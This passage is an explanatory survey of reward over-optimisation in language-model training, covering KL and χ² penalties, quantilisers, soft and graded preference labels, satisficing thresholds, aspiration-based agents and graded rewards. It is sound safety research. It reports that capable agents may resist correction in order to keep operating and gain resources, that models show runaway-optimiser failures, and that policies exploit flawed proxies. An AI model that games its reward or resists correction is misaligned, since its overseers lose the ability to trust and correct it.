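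They trained policies to control traffic, manage a pandemic, regulate blood glucose and respond to users as a language model. In each setting, the proxy and true rewards were correlated under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy without a penalty made the true reward worse than at the start. The new penalty prevented this and let the true reward improve. In some settings, a penalty on actions alone was hard to tune to do both. The χ² version was less sensitive to the choice of penalty strength than the KL version, and often achieved a higher true reward.

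### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't know beforehand when optimisation will turn harmful. In their view, this depends mainly on how the tail of the proxy's error compares with the tail of the true goal. Developers can't measure that error without a formula for the true goal, and no such formula is available because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many cases implicit. Even a perfectly specified objective would not be fully achieved in training, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisers stop short of the optimum.

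They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, and suggest stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. But their argument does not establish the point from which to measure that margin.

The methods above limit optimisation without locating the point at which it starts to do harm. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues stops where harm first becomes possible, which may be long before any occurs. Quantilisers require only an estimate of how much harm the reference policy does, and the χ² penalty requires only an estimate of how well the proxy tracks true value in that policy's responses. People can estimate both by judging a sample of those responses, without a formula for the true goal.

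Sampling also has limits, and here the pessimism of Maier and colleagues seems justified. Suppose the third output in the example had a probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in 50. A sample of 1,000 responses would miss it about 90% of the time. The remaining two outputs have perfectly correlated rewards, so the estimate of ρ would be 1 and the χ² method would apply no penalty. Training would then push the model towards the output that nobody had seen. A quantiliser is safer here because its cap doesn't depend on the estimate. Still, if a harm occurs once in a million responses, 10,000 judgements will probably not reveal it, and a quantiliser with q = 0.001 could make it as common as one in 1,000.

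If a goal is too vague to determine exactly where over-optimisation begins, a developer could choose θ wide enough to cover every reasonable reading of "reasonably short" and stop before the summaries get worse on any of them. The developer then doesn't have to pick one reading as the true one, but still has to decide which readings are reasonable, and a wider θ means stopping sooner.

How much reward is worth giving up for safety depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If a summariser gets worse, its developer can go back to an earlier version. Maier and colleagues are concerned with capable general-purpose agents, which they expect to resist correction because staying in operation and gaining resources would serve almost any goal. They acknowledge that this is disputed. If they are right, a developer can't rely on noticing the decline and restoring an earlier version, so a rule that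 sacrifices 44% of the reward might be worthwhile.

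## Learning a reward from rankings and graded comparisons

Besides limiting optimisation, a developer can try to improve the proxy itself, starting with the labels it is trained on. If the developer discards how strongly labellers preferred one output to another, as Stiennon's team did, the reward model can become far more confident about close calls than any labeller was, and an optimiser can exploit that confidence.

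### From choices to reward gaps

The loss that Stiennon's team used comes from the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward r and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Solving for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(P ÷ (1 − P)).

If 70% of people prefer A to B, the gap between their rewards is log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% preference gives a gap of 2.2, and a 99% preference gives 4.6. If everyone prefers A, no finite gap is large enough.

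The model therefore estimates how strongly people prefer A from how often they choose it. This makes sense if people disagree because of random slips, since slips rarely change the choice when one response is much better. In other cases it can mislead. If two summaries are identical except that one misspells a word, almost everyone will pick the correct one, so a trivial improvement produces a large gap in reward. When Stiennon's labellers split four to three over the summaries about wedding dresses, the implied gap was log(4 ÷ 3), or 0.29, however strongly each of them felt. An even split implies a gap of zero, whether everyone is indifferent or half strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B.

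### False confidence from single comparisons

Suppose ten people compare A with B and seven choose A. The total loss is −7 log σ(gap) − 3 log σ(−gap), which is lowest at a gap of 0.85, so training has a finite target. If only one person compares them and picks A, the loss is just −log σ(gap), which keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.69 at a gap of zero to 0.05 at 3 and 0.002 at 6. Such a label is called hard because it gives the winner a probability of 1. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, point out that a reward model can match a hard label exactly only if the gap is infinite.

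This does the most damage when two summaries are about equally good. The choice between them is then nearly random, but training still widens the reward gap in favour of whichever one was chosen.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how this can lead to over-optimisation. In one example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate that gap well, but compares the first with the third only once. Whichever response wins that single comparison, training pushes its lead over the other towards infinity. The third response wins with probability 0.27, and a policy optimised hard enough against the resulting reward will then always choose it, even though its true reward is 0.

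The gaps between rewards don't become infinite in real reward models, partly because developers usually stop training after one or two passes over the data. Zhu and colleagues explain that this helps because, when all rewards start out equal, a single training step changes each response's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. A response with only one win therefore can't get far ahead.

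An experiment in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that some false confidence can still remain. The researchers trained small reward models on 32,768 comparisons labelled by a much larger one. With only hard labels, a 2-billion-parameter model picked the right winner in 93.6% of new comparisons, but its average loss was 6.48. A model that gave both answers even odds every time would have scored 0.69. The trained model must therefore have been extremely confident about some comparisons that the larger model rated as close or decided the other way. When a quarter of the training comparisons were ties, the loss fell to 0.60, while accuracy rose only to 94.7%.

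The reward model's confidence matters because a KL-penalised policy weights responses by exp(reward ÷ λ). With λ = 0.5, a true reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 1.2. If training has inflated the gap to 4, the factor is almost 3,000.

### What a ranking leaves open

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so Zhu and colleagues have to set one response's reward to zero to get a unique solution. Labellers also compare only summaries of the same post, so the zero could be different for each post, and a score of 2 on one post need not mean the same as a score of 2 on another.

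Comparisons also don't show when a summary is good enough. If a labeller ranks three summaries, the ranking would look the same whether all three were excellent or all three were useless. Under the Bradley-Terry model, replacing a summary with one that 70% of people prefer always adds 0.85 to the reward, whether the first summary was useless or already satisfied the reader. The policy therefore gains as much from polishing a good summary as from repairing a bad one, if people prefer the new version by the same margin, and further improvements keep adding reward however good the summary already is.

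A developer who wants a cut-off has to ask labellers whether each summary is acceptable. Asking how much better the preferred summary is would not help, because "much better" is still a comparison.

### When "equally good" does not add up

If labellers may also call two summaries equally good, giving every such pair equal rewards can lead to a contradiction. In *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2018), Halpern discusses a person who likes sweet coffee and can't taste a single grain of sugar. She is indifferent between a cup with no sugar and a cup with one grain, between one grain and two, and so on up to 1,000 grains, but she clearly prefers the last cup to the first, so her indifference is intransitive.

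Halpern explains this with a robot whose sweetness sensor gives a reading of 0 for about 0 to 9 grains of sugar, 1 for 10 to 19, and so on. Because the sensor is slightly unreliable, readings for the same amount of sugar can differ by one. The robot therefore reports two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one. If cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains give readings of 0, 1 and 2, the robot reports the 15-grain cup as equal in sweetness to each of the others, but reports the 5-grain and 25-grain cups as different.

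The readings form a consistent order, so Halpern concludes that intransitive reports don't require intransitive perceptions. Coffees reported as "equally sweet" needn't have identical readings. He also notes that the same cup can give different readings at different tastings, since three sweet coffees may dull the taste of the fourth. The taster's cut-off for "sweet" may vary too. Similarly, a labeller might call a 140-word summary short if the previous few were long, and long if they were short.

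The Bradley-Terry model makes this mistake if we treat "equally good" as a 50% preference. Suppose labellers split evenly between summaries A and B and between B and C, but 90% prefer A to C. The first two results imply reward gaps of zero, and therefore no gap between A and C, but the third implies a gap of 2.2. Fitting all three results with equal weight gives gaps of about 0.58, 0.58 and 1.15. The model then predicts a 64% preference where labellers were evenly split and 76% where 90% agreed.

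A single reward can fit such judgements if we add a tolerance and assume that labellers report a tie whenever the gap in reward is smaller than it. But we use the tolerance only to train the reward model. We optimise the policy against the reward alone, so even the smallest gap counts. If the reward rises slightly with each extra word, the policy can earn more reward by adding words, even though no labeller could tell each response from the one a word shorter.

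### Graded labels and their losses

When labellers do report how much better one response is, developers can use the answer in several ways. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three earlier methods. In the table, g is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. The settings run from "significantly better" down to weaker preferences.

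| Method | Loss | Example settings | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −log σ(g) | None | Infinite |
| Margin | −log σ(g − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 | Infinite |
| Scaled loss | −m log σ(g) | m = 3, 2, 1 | Infinite |
| Soft label | −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 2.9, 1.7, 1.1, 0.6 |

Margins and scaling make training push harder on strong preferences, but with either method the loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, even for a pair marked "negligibly better". Of these methods, only soft labels remove the incentive to widen gaps without limit. A soft label replaces certainty about which response is better with a probability p, so the loss is lowest when the gap is log(p ÷ (1 − p)).

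Somebody then has to choose p. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the first response. They assume that labels are correct on average even if individual labellers are wrong, and compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Unlike the weight of an ox, the share of people who prefer a summary depends on whom we count. Labellers following this instruction also have to estimate other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

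Kim and colleagues calculate p from separate ratings of the two responses, as σ(k × difference in ratings). With k = 0.5, a one-point lead on a ten-point scale gives a p of 62%, and a six-point lead gives 95%. They choose the k that best predicts held-out preferences.

Soft labels also work in direct preference optimisation (DPO), where g is the gap between the policy's implicit rewards. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that the ordinary soft-label loss needlessly forces the two implicit rewards to be equal when a pair is tied. It proposes the loss −log σ((2p − 1)g) instead. A pair with p = 0.5 then has no effect, and a pair with p close to 1 counts almost fully. However, for any p above 0.5 the loss again keeps falling as g grows towards infinity, so this method only slows the growth of false confidence.

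Another option is to model ties directly. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter θ of at least 1:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + θe^r(B)).

The probability of preferring B has the same form, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With θ = 1 there are no ties. With θ = 2 and a gap of 1, people prefer A 58% of the time, prefer B 15% of the time and report a tie 27% of the time.

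Suppose the labelling form doesn't allow ties, and labellers who see no difference choose at random. A now wins 71% of the time, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 0.90 instead of 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that forced choices always shrink gaps in this way when there are enough comparisons for the random choices to average out. This is consistent with the argument that hard labels inflate gaps, because inflation occurs when a pair has only one or two comparisons. A dataset that covers some kinds of response well and others thinly could have both problems.

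Developers sometimes drop close comparisons. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, labellers for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, but Meta merged the top two for training and discarded the pairs rated lower. This avoids false confidence about the discarded pairs but loses the information that they were close.

### Learning where "slightly" ends

Most of these methods need a developer to assign a number to "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead divide the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each label, and learn the cut-points between them from the labelled data, together with the rewards.

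Suppose the cut-points are at 1, 2 and 3, with matching ones at −1, −2 and −3. Gaps between −1 and 1 count as "about equal", those from 1 to 2 as "slightly better", those from 2 to 3 as "better", and larger ones as "significantly better". Labellers are noisy, so the chance of a label with lower cut-point a and upper cut-point b is

σ(b − gap) − σ(a − gap).

If A scores 1.5 higher than B, the model gives a 30% probability to "about equal", 24% to "slightly better", 20% to "better" and 18% to "significantly better". The remaining 8% goes to labels that prefer B. The middle interval, for "about equal", gives the model the tolerance that Halpern's robot needs. One version of the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label people chose.

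A pair labelled "slightly better" now has a finite best gap, halfway between its two cut-points, but a pair labelled "significantly better" has no upper cut-point, so its best gap is still infinite. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if a model places every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all its rewards and cut-points by the same factor always lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large cut-points to prevent this, so the model's confidence depends partly on a setting that the labels don't determine.

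Learning the cut-points helps with vague labels because nobody has to decide in advance where "slightly" ends. When the researchers shifted between 25% and 100% of the labels by one level, the score on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models can pick the better of two responses, stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. The cut-points can adjust for a consistent habit of exaggerating or understating. But the model has one set of cut-points for everyone, so if one labeller writes "significantly better" where another writes "slightly better", the learned cut-points will be a compromise that may fit neither.

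### Evidence from accuracy and win rates

Graded labels often produce more accurate reward models. Liu, Pan and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a larger model. Its RewardBench accuracy was 76.7% with hard labels, 80.2% with three-level labels, 81.0% with five-level labels and 81.9% with the larger model's exact probabilities. Most of the gain came from adding a tie option as the third level. Accuracy barely changed on comparisons similar to the training data, so graded labels mainly helped the model generalise.

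Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons graded on seven levels, using two datasets and three base models. Their main version had the highest average in three of the six combinations on the RewardBench benchmark and in four on RM-Bench. In the rest, a simpler method or another version of their own scored highest. On 448 held-out comparisons, the main version predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted cut-points to three existing kinds of reward model after training, the best of them predicted the exact label 16.1% of the time.

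The confidence of the errors is more relevant to over-optimisation. A reward model trained with hard labels made 433 errors on RewardBench, scoring the worse response higher by 3.8 on average and by as much as 20. The version with learned cut-points made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.5 and none above 2.5. The smaller number of errors is a real improvement. The smaller margins are harder to interpret, because dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would shrink its error margins tenfold without correcting any rankings. A developer could then cancel out this rescaling by dividing λ by ten.

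Kim and colleagues trained policies using DPO with and without soft labels, and used GPT-4 to score their answers out of ten. On a dataset rated by GPT-4, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 7.40 with hard labels and 7.53 with soft ones. On a dataset based on Reddit votes, the model started at 6.84, fell to 6.49 with hard labels and rose to 7.23 with soft ones. But a single score after training doesn't show when the hard-label model began to decline, or whether the soft-label model would have declined later.

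Accuracy at predicting preferences is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a policy. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, the ordinary soft-label loss predicted preferences best on average, but often produced worse responses than hard labels. On planning everyday tasks, the soft-label policy beat a larger model 76.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% for hard labels and 85.5% for the paper's own loss. The paper explains this with a simulation in which most of the training examples had low rewards. The soft-label loss reproduced the preferences accurately, but the most probable response was still poor. The hard-label policy had moved further towards high rewards, so stronger optimisation helped in this case. The same AI system supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rates may favour whichever method best fits that system's preferences.

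### Evidence from gold reward

None of these results shows whether graded labels stop the true reward from falling as optimisation increases. Some papers that claim to reduce over-optimisation use the word for something else. The DPO paper on geometric averaging measures how fast the gap between implicit rewards grows. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses the term for predicted preferences that approach certainty, and proves that its training penalty prevents this. A reward model that is never certain can still rank the wrong response higher, so the proof doesn't rule out a fall in true reward.

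The evidence from gold rewards is thin. The most direct test comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose method, iterative data smoothing, starts with hard labels and softens them during training. After each pass over the data, the label y for each comparison becomes

new y = (1 − s) × old y + s × σ(current gap),

where s controls how fast labels change. With s = 0.7, if the model gives the winner a 60% chance after the first pass, the label drops from 1 to 0.72.

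In the example with three responses, the pair with 1,000 comparisons moves the rewards quickly, so its gap approaches the right size before its labels have changed much. The pair with one comparison moves the rewards slowly, and its label fades towards ½ before a large gap can form. Smoothing for too long would also erase the well-supported gap. Zhu and colleagues prove that their simplified equations settle only where the gap is zero and the label is ½. The method therefore relies on stopping in time, so they kept the version of the reward model with the lowest loss on held-out data.

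The first test of smoothing was a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses. As the allowed KL divergence increased, the true reward under ordinary training eventually fell, while smoothing led to the best response. The simulation was designed to be hard for ordinary training and was run with only one random seed.

For language models, they used a 6-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, and a 125-million-parameter policy. They chose the winner of each comparison at random, with probabilities set by the gap in gold reward. With ordinary training, the gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning, but with smoothing it kept rising. For both methods, the researchers chose the version of the reward model with the lowest held-out loss, so the ordinary reward models had already benefited from early stopping.

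This supports the claim that softer labels can reduce over-optimisation, but it doesn't show how. Smoothing shrinks reward gaps, which has the same effect as raising λ, so over-optimisation may have fallen only because the policy moved less in the same number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given divergence. A clearer test would compare hard and soft labels at the same divergence, with larger policies and with labels from people.

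Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to random variation in the labels, but acknowledge that bias may also contribute. Neither softer labels nor more data can remove a bias that labellers share, although more data does average out random errors, as in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues with noisy labels. Suppose 55% of people prefer a summary to another half as long. An accurate soft label gives a reward gap of only 0.2, which is hardly overconfident. But if the reward model extends the pattern, ten doublings of length add 2 to the reward, and the policy scores higher with a summary of about 100,000 words than with one of 100.

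## Specifying a goal by a threshold

A reward model trained on comparisons keeps rewarding improvement after a summary is good enough. A developer can remove that incentive with a threshold. For "a reasonably short summary", the reward might be 1 for any summary of at most 100 words and 0 for anything longer. A 40-word summary then gets the same reward as a 90-word one, so the policy has no incentive to cut further.

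In 1955 Herbert Simon introduced satisficing, which means looking for an option that meets some level of aspiration rather than for the best one. A survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, *Satisficing*, finds that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when people know the probabilities involved, but can be highly effective when they don't. Developers rarely know how likely a proxy is to fail, which counts in favour of satisficing.

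### What training does with a cut-off

All summaries that pass have the same reward, so training with a KL penalty makes them more likely by the same factor and leaves their relative odds unchanged. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's summaries follow a normal distribution with a mean of 140 words and a standard deviation of 20. Then 2.3% of them have at most 100 words, and training with λ = 0.1 raises this to 99.8%. Lowering λ further changes very little, because nearly all the summaries already pass. The KL divergence can't exceed log(1 ÷ 0.023), or about 3.8 nats, however small λ is.

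The trained policy's summaries bunch just below the cut-off. Very short summaries were rare to begin with, so 73% of the summaries that pass have between 90 and 100 words.

If the reward has another term, that term decides which of the passing summaries the policy writes, even if its weight is tiny. Suppose a developer adds 0.01 for every fact in a summary, intending only to break ties. One more fact multiplies a summary's odds by 1.1 when λ = 0.1, but by 22,000 when λ = 0.001, and the policy will then cram as many facts as it can into 100 words. The cut-off stops the policy over-optimising length, but the number of facts is also a proxy, and readability, which the reward omits, can now fall to its minimum.

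A cut-off also gives training nothing to reinforce if the reference policy never writes a summary that passes, because summaries of 101 and 10,000 words both earn zero. Smoother rewards avoid this problem.

### Random, first or most certain

A threshold doesn't determine which passing option a system picks. The system could pick one at random, take the first one it finds, or choose the one most likely to pass. These designs are easy to confuse, but their risks differ.

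Picking at random from the summaries that pass gives the same result as a quantiliser. If a fraction p of the reference policy's summaries pass, each of them becomes 1/p times as likely and the rest get probability zero, which is what a quantiliser with q = p does. The quantiliser's bound on harm therefore applies. In the example p is 0.023, so any harm can become at most 44 times as common. For a shorter article, where half of the reference policy's summaries have at most 100 words, the factor is only 2. A fixed cut-off therefore optimises much harder on some requests than on others, while a quantiliser with a fixed q applies the same pressure to every request by letting the cut-off vary.

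The equivalence holds only if "at random" means in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities. A program that picked uniformly from all possible strings of at most 100 words would nearly always pick gibberish.

Taking the first acceptable summary is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy's acceptable summaries if the system draws from that policy until one passes. In the example, this takes 44 draws on average. But a program that searches in a different order, such as trying the easiest edits first, might delete everything after the hundredth word, and the bound would not cover that result.

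The first option to pass may also have passed by luck. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study repeated choices among options that succeed with unknown probabilities. Their rule picks the option with the highest value of

number of tries × (average result − aspiration level).

Suppose one option has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two, and the aspiration level is 0.3. Their values are 7 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.7 and 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6, so the rule picks the option with the lower average because more evidence supports it. If the level is 0.7, both values are negative and the rule picks the less-tried option, which might still turn out to be good enough. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if some option really exceeds the level, the rule eventually settles on options that do. They also point out that satisficing becomes optimising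 when the level lies between the best option and the second best, because only the best can then pass. Similarly, raising the bar for summaries makes p smaller and the system optimise more strongly.

Maximising the probability of passing is the riskiest of these designs. It does no damage when the assistant can check the result for itself, as with a word count, because the assistant can become certain that it has passed and then has nothing more to gain. When success depends on a judge or on events elsewhere, as in the earlier example of the machine that wants at least one pink car, the assistant cannot be certain, and further effort can still raise the probability. Suppose an agent earns 1 if an editor receives the summary by noon, and each email has an independent 99% chance of arriving. A second copy raises the chance of success to 99.99%, a third raises it to 99.9999%, and every further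 copy raises it again.

### Holding each proxy at its useful limit

A developer can also set the threshold where a proxy stops being useful, instead of where a result seems good enough. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations.

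Each line received two proxy scores. METEOR measures how closely the line's wording matches what the person in the transcript said next. The intent score is 1 if the line has the same purpose as the person's reply, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise. A separate evaluation score stood in for the true goal. It combined three other measures of overlap with the human reply and three measures of variety in the wording. The researchers chose it because it would show over-optimisation, not because it matched human judgement.

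They first trained policies on each proxy separately, without a KL penalty, and both times the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the value of a proxy at this turning point its proxy point. Since training on one proxy also affects the other, they then fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both proxies together. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. These values differed from the proxy points found separately and worked better as a pair of targets.

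The final training run keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding the average of each proxy at its target. To do this, it maximises

−KL + w₁ × (METEOR − 0.23) + w₂ × (intent − 0.48).

The weights w₁ and w₂ are Lagrange multipliers, which change during training. A weight rises while its proxy is below target and falls while the proxy is above it. If a weight becomes negative, training pushes that proxy back down. The developer therefore doesn't have to find the right weights in advance.

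This version had the best evaluation score at the end of training. A version that required each proxy to be at least at its target did almost as well, though its intent score drifted past the target. Both beat ordinary training with fixed weights and a KL penalty. Another version maximised the proxies without letting them exceed their targets. It did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. In runs three times as long, holding the proxies at their targets remained more stable than ordinary training.

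Lowering the targets by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. Raising them by 10% led the policy to over-optimise the proxies. A 10% change is large here, because intent scores in these experiments varied only between about 0.42 and 0.52, and moving a target of 0.48 by 10% shifts it by almost half of that range. The experiment therefore doesn't show that small errors in the targets do much harm.

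A more serious limitation is that someone has to measure the true goal to find the turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find them, and allowed ten runs for tuning the weights in ordinary training. They also developed a method that adjusts the targets within a single, longer run, though it sometimes settled on targets that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. This method still requires repeated measurements of the evaluation score.

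The method also controls only averages. An average intent score of 0.48 means that 48% of the lines match the intended type. Averages are especially risky if a proxy has heavy-tailed errors, because minimising KL divergence while meeting a target average would favour the rare, enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues described. METEOR and intent scores can't produce such errors because they never exceed 1, but many learned reward models have no upper limit.

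*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reimplemented the method to compare it with its own, replacing the two simple scores with a single learned reward model. It found the turning point by training without a KL penalty and checking the results against a gold model, so it too relied on a stand-in for the true goal.

### Aiming inside a range

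The forum post *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* notes that an agent told to achieve at least some expected total could still maximise it. The post describes agents that aim for a particular value instead. It is part of the SatisfIA project, which gives the example of a system that manages the climate. The system is told to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than to maximise some function of warming and GDP.

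*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several measures at once. The user specifies an aspiration set, which contains every acceptable combination of expected totals. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €10. The agent needs a model of its environment that has a finite number of states, gives the probable results of every action, and never allows a return to an earlier state.

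With a single measure, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Working backwards from the end, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could achieve after each action.
2. Choose a candidate action freely. Shift the target just far enough to fit within that action's range, and shrink it if it is too wide.
3. If the shifted target lies outside the original one, choose a second action that errs in the opposite direction. Pick between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back to the original target. The free choice gets the highest probability that this allows.
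4. Act, observe the new state, and give it a target of its own, chosen so that the targets of all the possible new states average out correctly. Then repeat from step 2.

Suppose an assistant aims for an expected summary length of 100 words and must choose an outline. A detailed outline leads to summaries of 110 to 150 words, and a sparse one to summaries of 60 to 90. If the assistant's free choice is the detailed outline, it sets that outline's target to 110 words. It gives the sparse outline a target of 90 and tosses a fair coin to choose between the two, so the expected length is exactly 100 words.

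Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will fall inside the aspiration set if the set is achievable and the model is correct. This guarantee doesn't cover individual outcomes. In the example, no summary has 100 words and half are longer. The researchers suggest favouring actions that reduce variation between outcomes, but this heuristic has no guarantee. When there are several measures, the algorithm must also find a set of reference plans that surround the target, and the researchers have no proof of how long this takes. In their simulations, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures.

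The free choice in step 2 might improve safety. The agent can choose at random, stay close to a trusted policy, or avoid states from which a malfunction could make events very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimising any of these criteria, because that could itself have unintended consequences.

Users can also set targets for probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance that the editor receives the summary and at most a 1% chance that anyone else does. A single email meets the first target, and nothing in the algorithm favours sending a second. However, the algorithm needs a complete and correct model of the environment, which few real environments have. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* adapts the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and reports promising preliminary results in simple problems where the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options.

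Language models may not stop at a target they are given. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested them on tasks inspired by biology and economics, including some that required holding a quantity at a target rather than maximising it. They found systematic failures that resembled runaway optimisation. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in a forum post about the work, *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that they wanted to know whether the dangers of unbounded maximisation, discussed mostly for reinforcement-learning agents, also apply to language models. They concluded that these dangers clearly do apply. The tests measured how models behave when given a task, so they don't show what would happen if a developer used a threshold as the training reward.

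### How much harm an arbitrary line does

Any exact limit for "reasonably short" is arbitrary. The exact position of such a limit usually matters little, because few cases lie close to it. Optimisation changes this by moving cases towards the limit, where the verdict is hardest to defend. In the example with normally distributed lengths, lowering the limit from 100 words to 90 would reverse the verdict on just 1.7% of the reference policy's summaries, but on about 73% of those from the policy trained to stay within 100 words.

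One reply is to set the threshold well inside the range that everyone accepts. If every reasonable reader would call an 80-word summary of the article short, a limit of 80 words is just as arbitrary as one of 100, but every summary that meets it is clearly short. To set such a limit, the developer only needs to know some lengths that clearly qualify, not where "reasonably short" ends.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) offers some evidence for this reply. It applies satisficing to language models by maximising one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. To check that a threshold makes sense, the researchers sampled responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with a harmlessness reward model, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. Scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher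 to be harmless, so the researchers argue that raising the score further towards zero is unnecessary.

Their method, SITAlign, adjusts the probability of each token as the model writes, without changing the model's weights. As in the work of Moskovitz and colleagues, Lagrange multipliers set the weight of each secondary reward, and a multiplier is zero when its reward exceeds the required threshold. On a safety dataset, SITAlign met the harmlessness threshold and beat a method that uses a weighted sum of rewards by 22.3% in GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness.

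This doesn't show that the region above −12 is safe under optimisation. Up to a tenth of the responses there may have been harmful, and the responses came from a model that nobody had optimised to reach −12. A policy trained to score above −12 could learn to produce the harmful responses that the reward model overrates. SITAlign's requirement also applies to expected scores, so an equal mix of responses scoring −2 and −20 would meet it with an average of −11. The experiments compare methods but don't test whether quality falls as optimisation gets stronger.

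Adding a safety margin makes the length more clearly acceptable but weakens the protection against harms the limit doesn't measure. Lowering the limit from 100 words to 80 reduces the share of the reference policy's summaries that pass from 2.3% to 0.13%. Even if the system picks at random among those that pass, other kinds of harm could then become up to 740 times as common as under the reference policy, rather than 44 times. The developer can avoid much of this increase by first instructing the reference policy to write shorter summaries, so that more of them pass.

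Some requests may have no clearly acceptable region. If an article is complicated enough, any summary that every reader would call short might leave out so much that some readers would not call it faithful. Moving the length limit then only changes which of the two requirements readers dispute.

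## Specifying a goal by a graded or saturating reward

A cut-off at 100 words leaves a trained policy's summaries bunched just inside the limit, where a small mistake about the limit does the most damage. A graded reward can draw them further in. Suppose a summary of L words earns

- 1 if L is at most 80,
- (150 − L) ÷ 70 if L is between 80 and 150,
- 0 if L is 150 or more.

Mathematicians call such a rule a membership function. It gives each length a number between 0 and 1, which is the degree to which that length counts as "reasonably short".

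Suppose the user's real limit is 95 words, but the developer doesn't know it. A 98-word summary is too long, but a cut-off at 100 words still gives it the full reward. The membership function gives it 0.74, and shortening it to 90 words would add 0.11. If the reference policy's summaries again average 140 words with a standard deviation of 20, then after training with λ = 0.05, 96% of the trained policy's summaries are 95 words or fewer under the membership function, compared with 54% under the cut-off.

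This stronger pull requires more optimisation. Summaries of at most 80 words become about 350 times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas the cut-off makes no summary more than 44 times as likely. If the user would have accepted 140 words, the policy leaves out facts for no benefit. The slope has a clearer advantage early in training. A policy that never writes fewer than 100 words learns nothing from the cut-off, but the membership function gives it 0.43 for 120 words and 0.57 for 110, so training can reinforce the shorter summaries.

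Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2017), in *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration for Autonomous Robots*, represent vague requirements as fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degrees. Their example is a home-care robot that should move "slowly" to avoid harmful collisions but must still reach its user in time. They drew two membership functions for the speed limit. Under the S-shaped function, limits below 3 units were highly desirable and a limit of 5 was very undesirable. The straight-line function was more tolerant of speeds in between. They acknowledge that the choice of function expresses the designer's subjective judgement.

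Morse and colleagues used these functions to compare 540 designs, not to train a robot. Each design gets the score of the worst action it permits, so a robot that is allowed to move at 5 units scores the same as one that always does. The designer then picks the design with the highest membership among those with a high enough chance of reaching the user. Training on an average reward is more lenient, because the average can stay high even if a few summaries are enormous.

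### When the shape of a reward makes no difference

A strictly increasing transformation, such as the sigmoid, always keeps the higher of two scores higher. Best-of-n selects the response with the highest score, so it selects the same response whether or not the scores are transformed in this way.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, give a formula that makes this explicit. If no two responses tie, then

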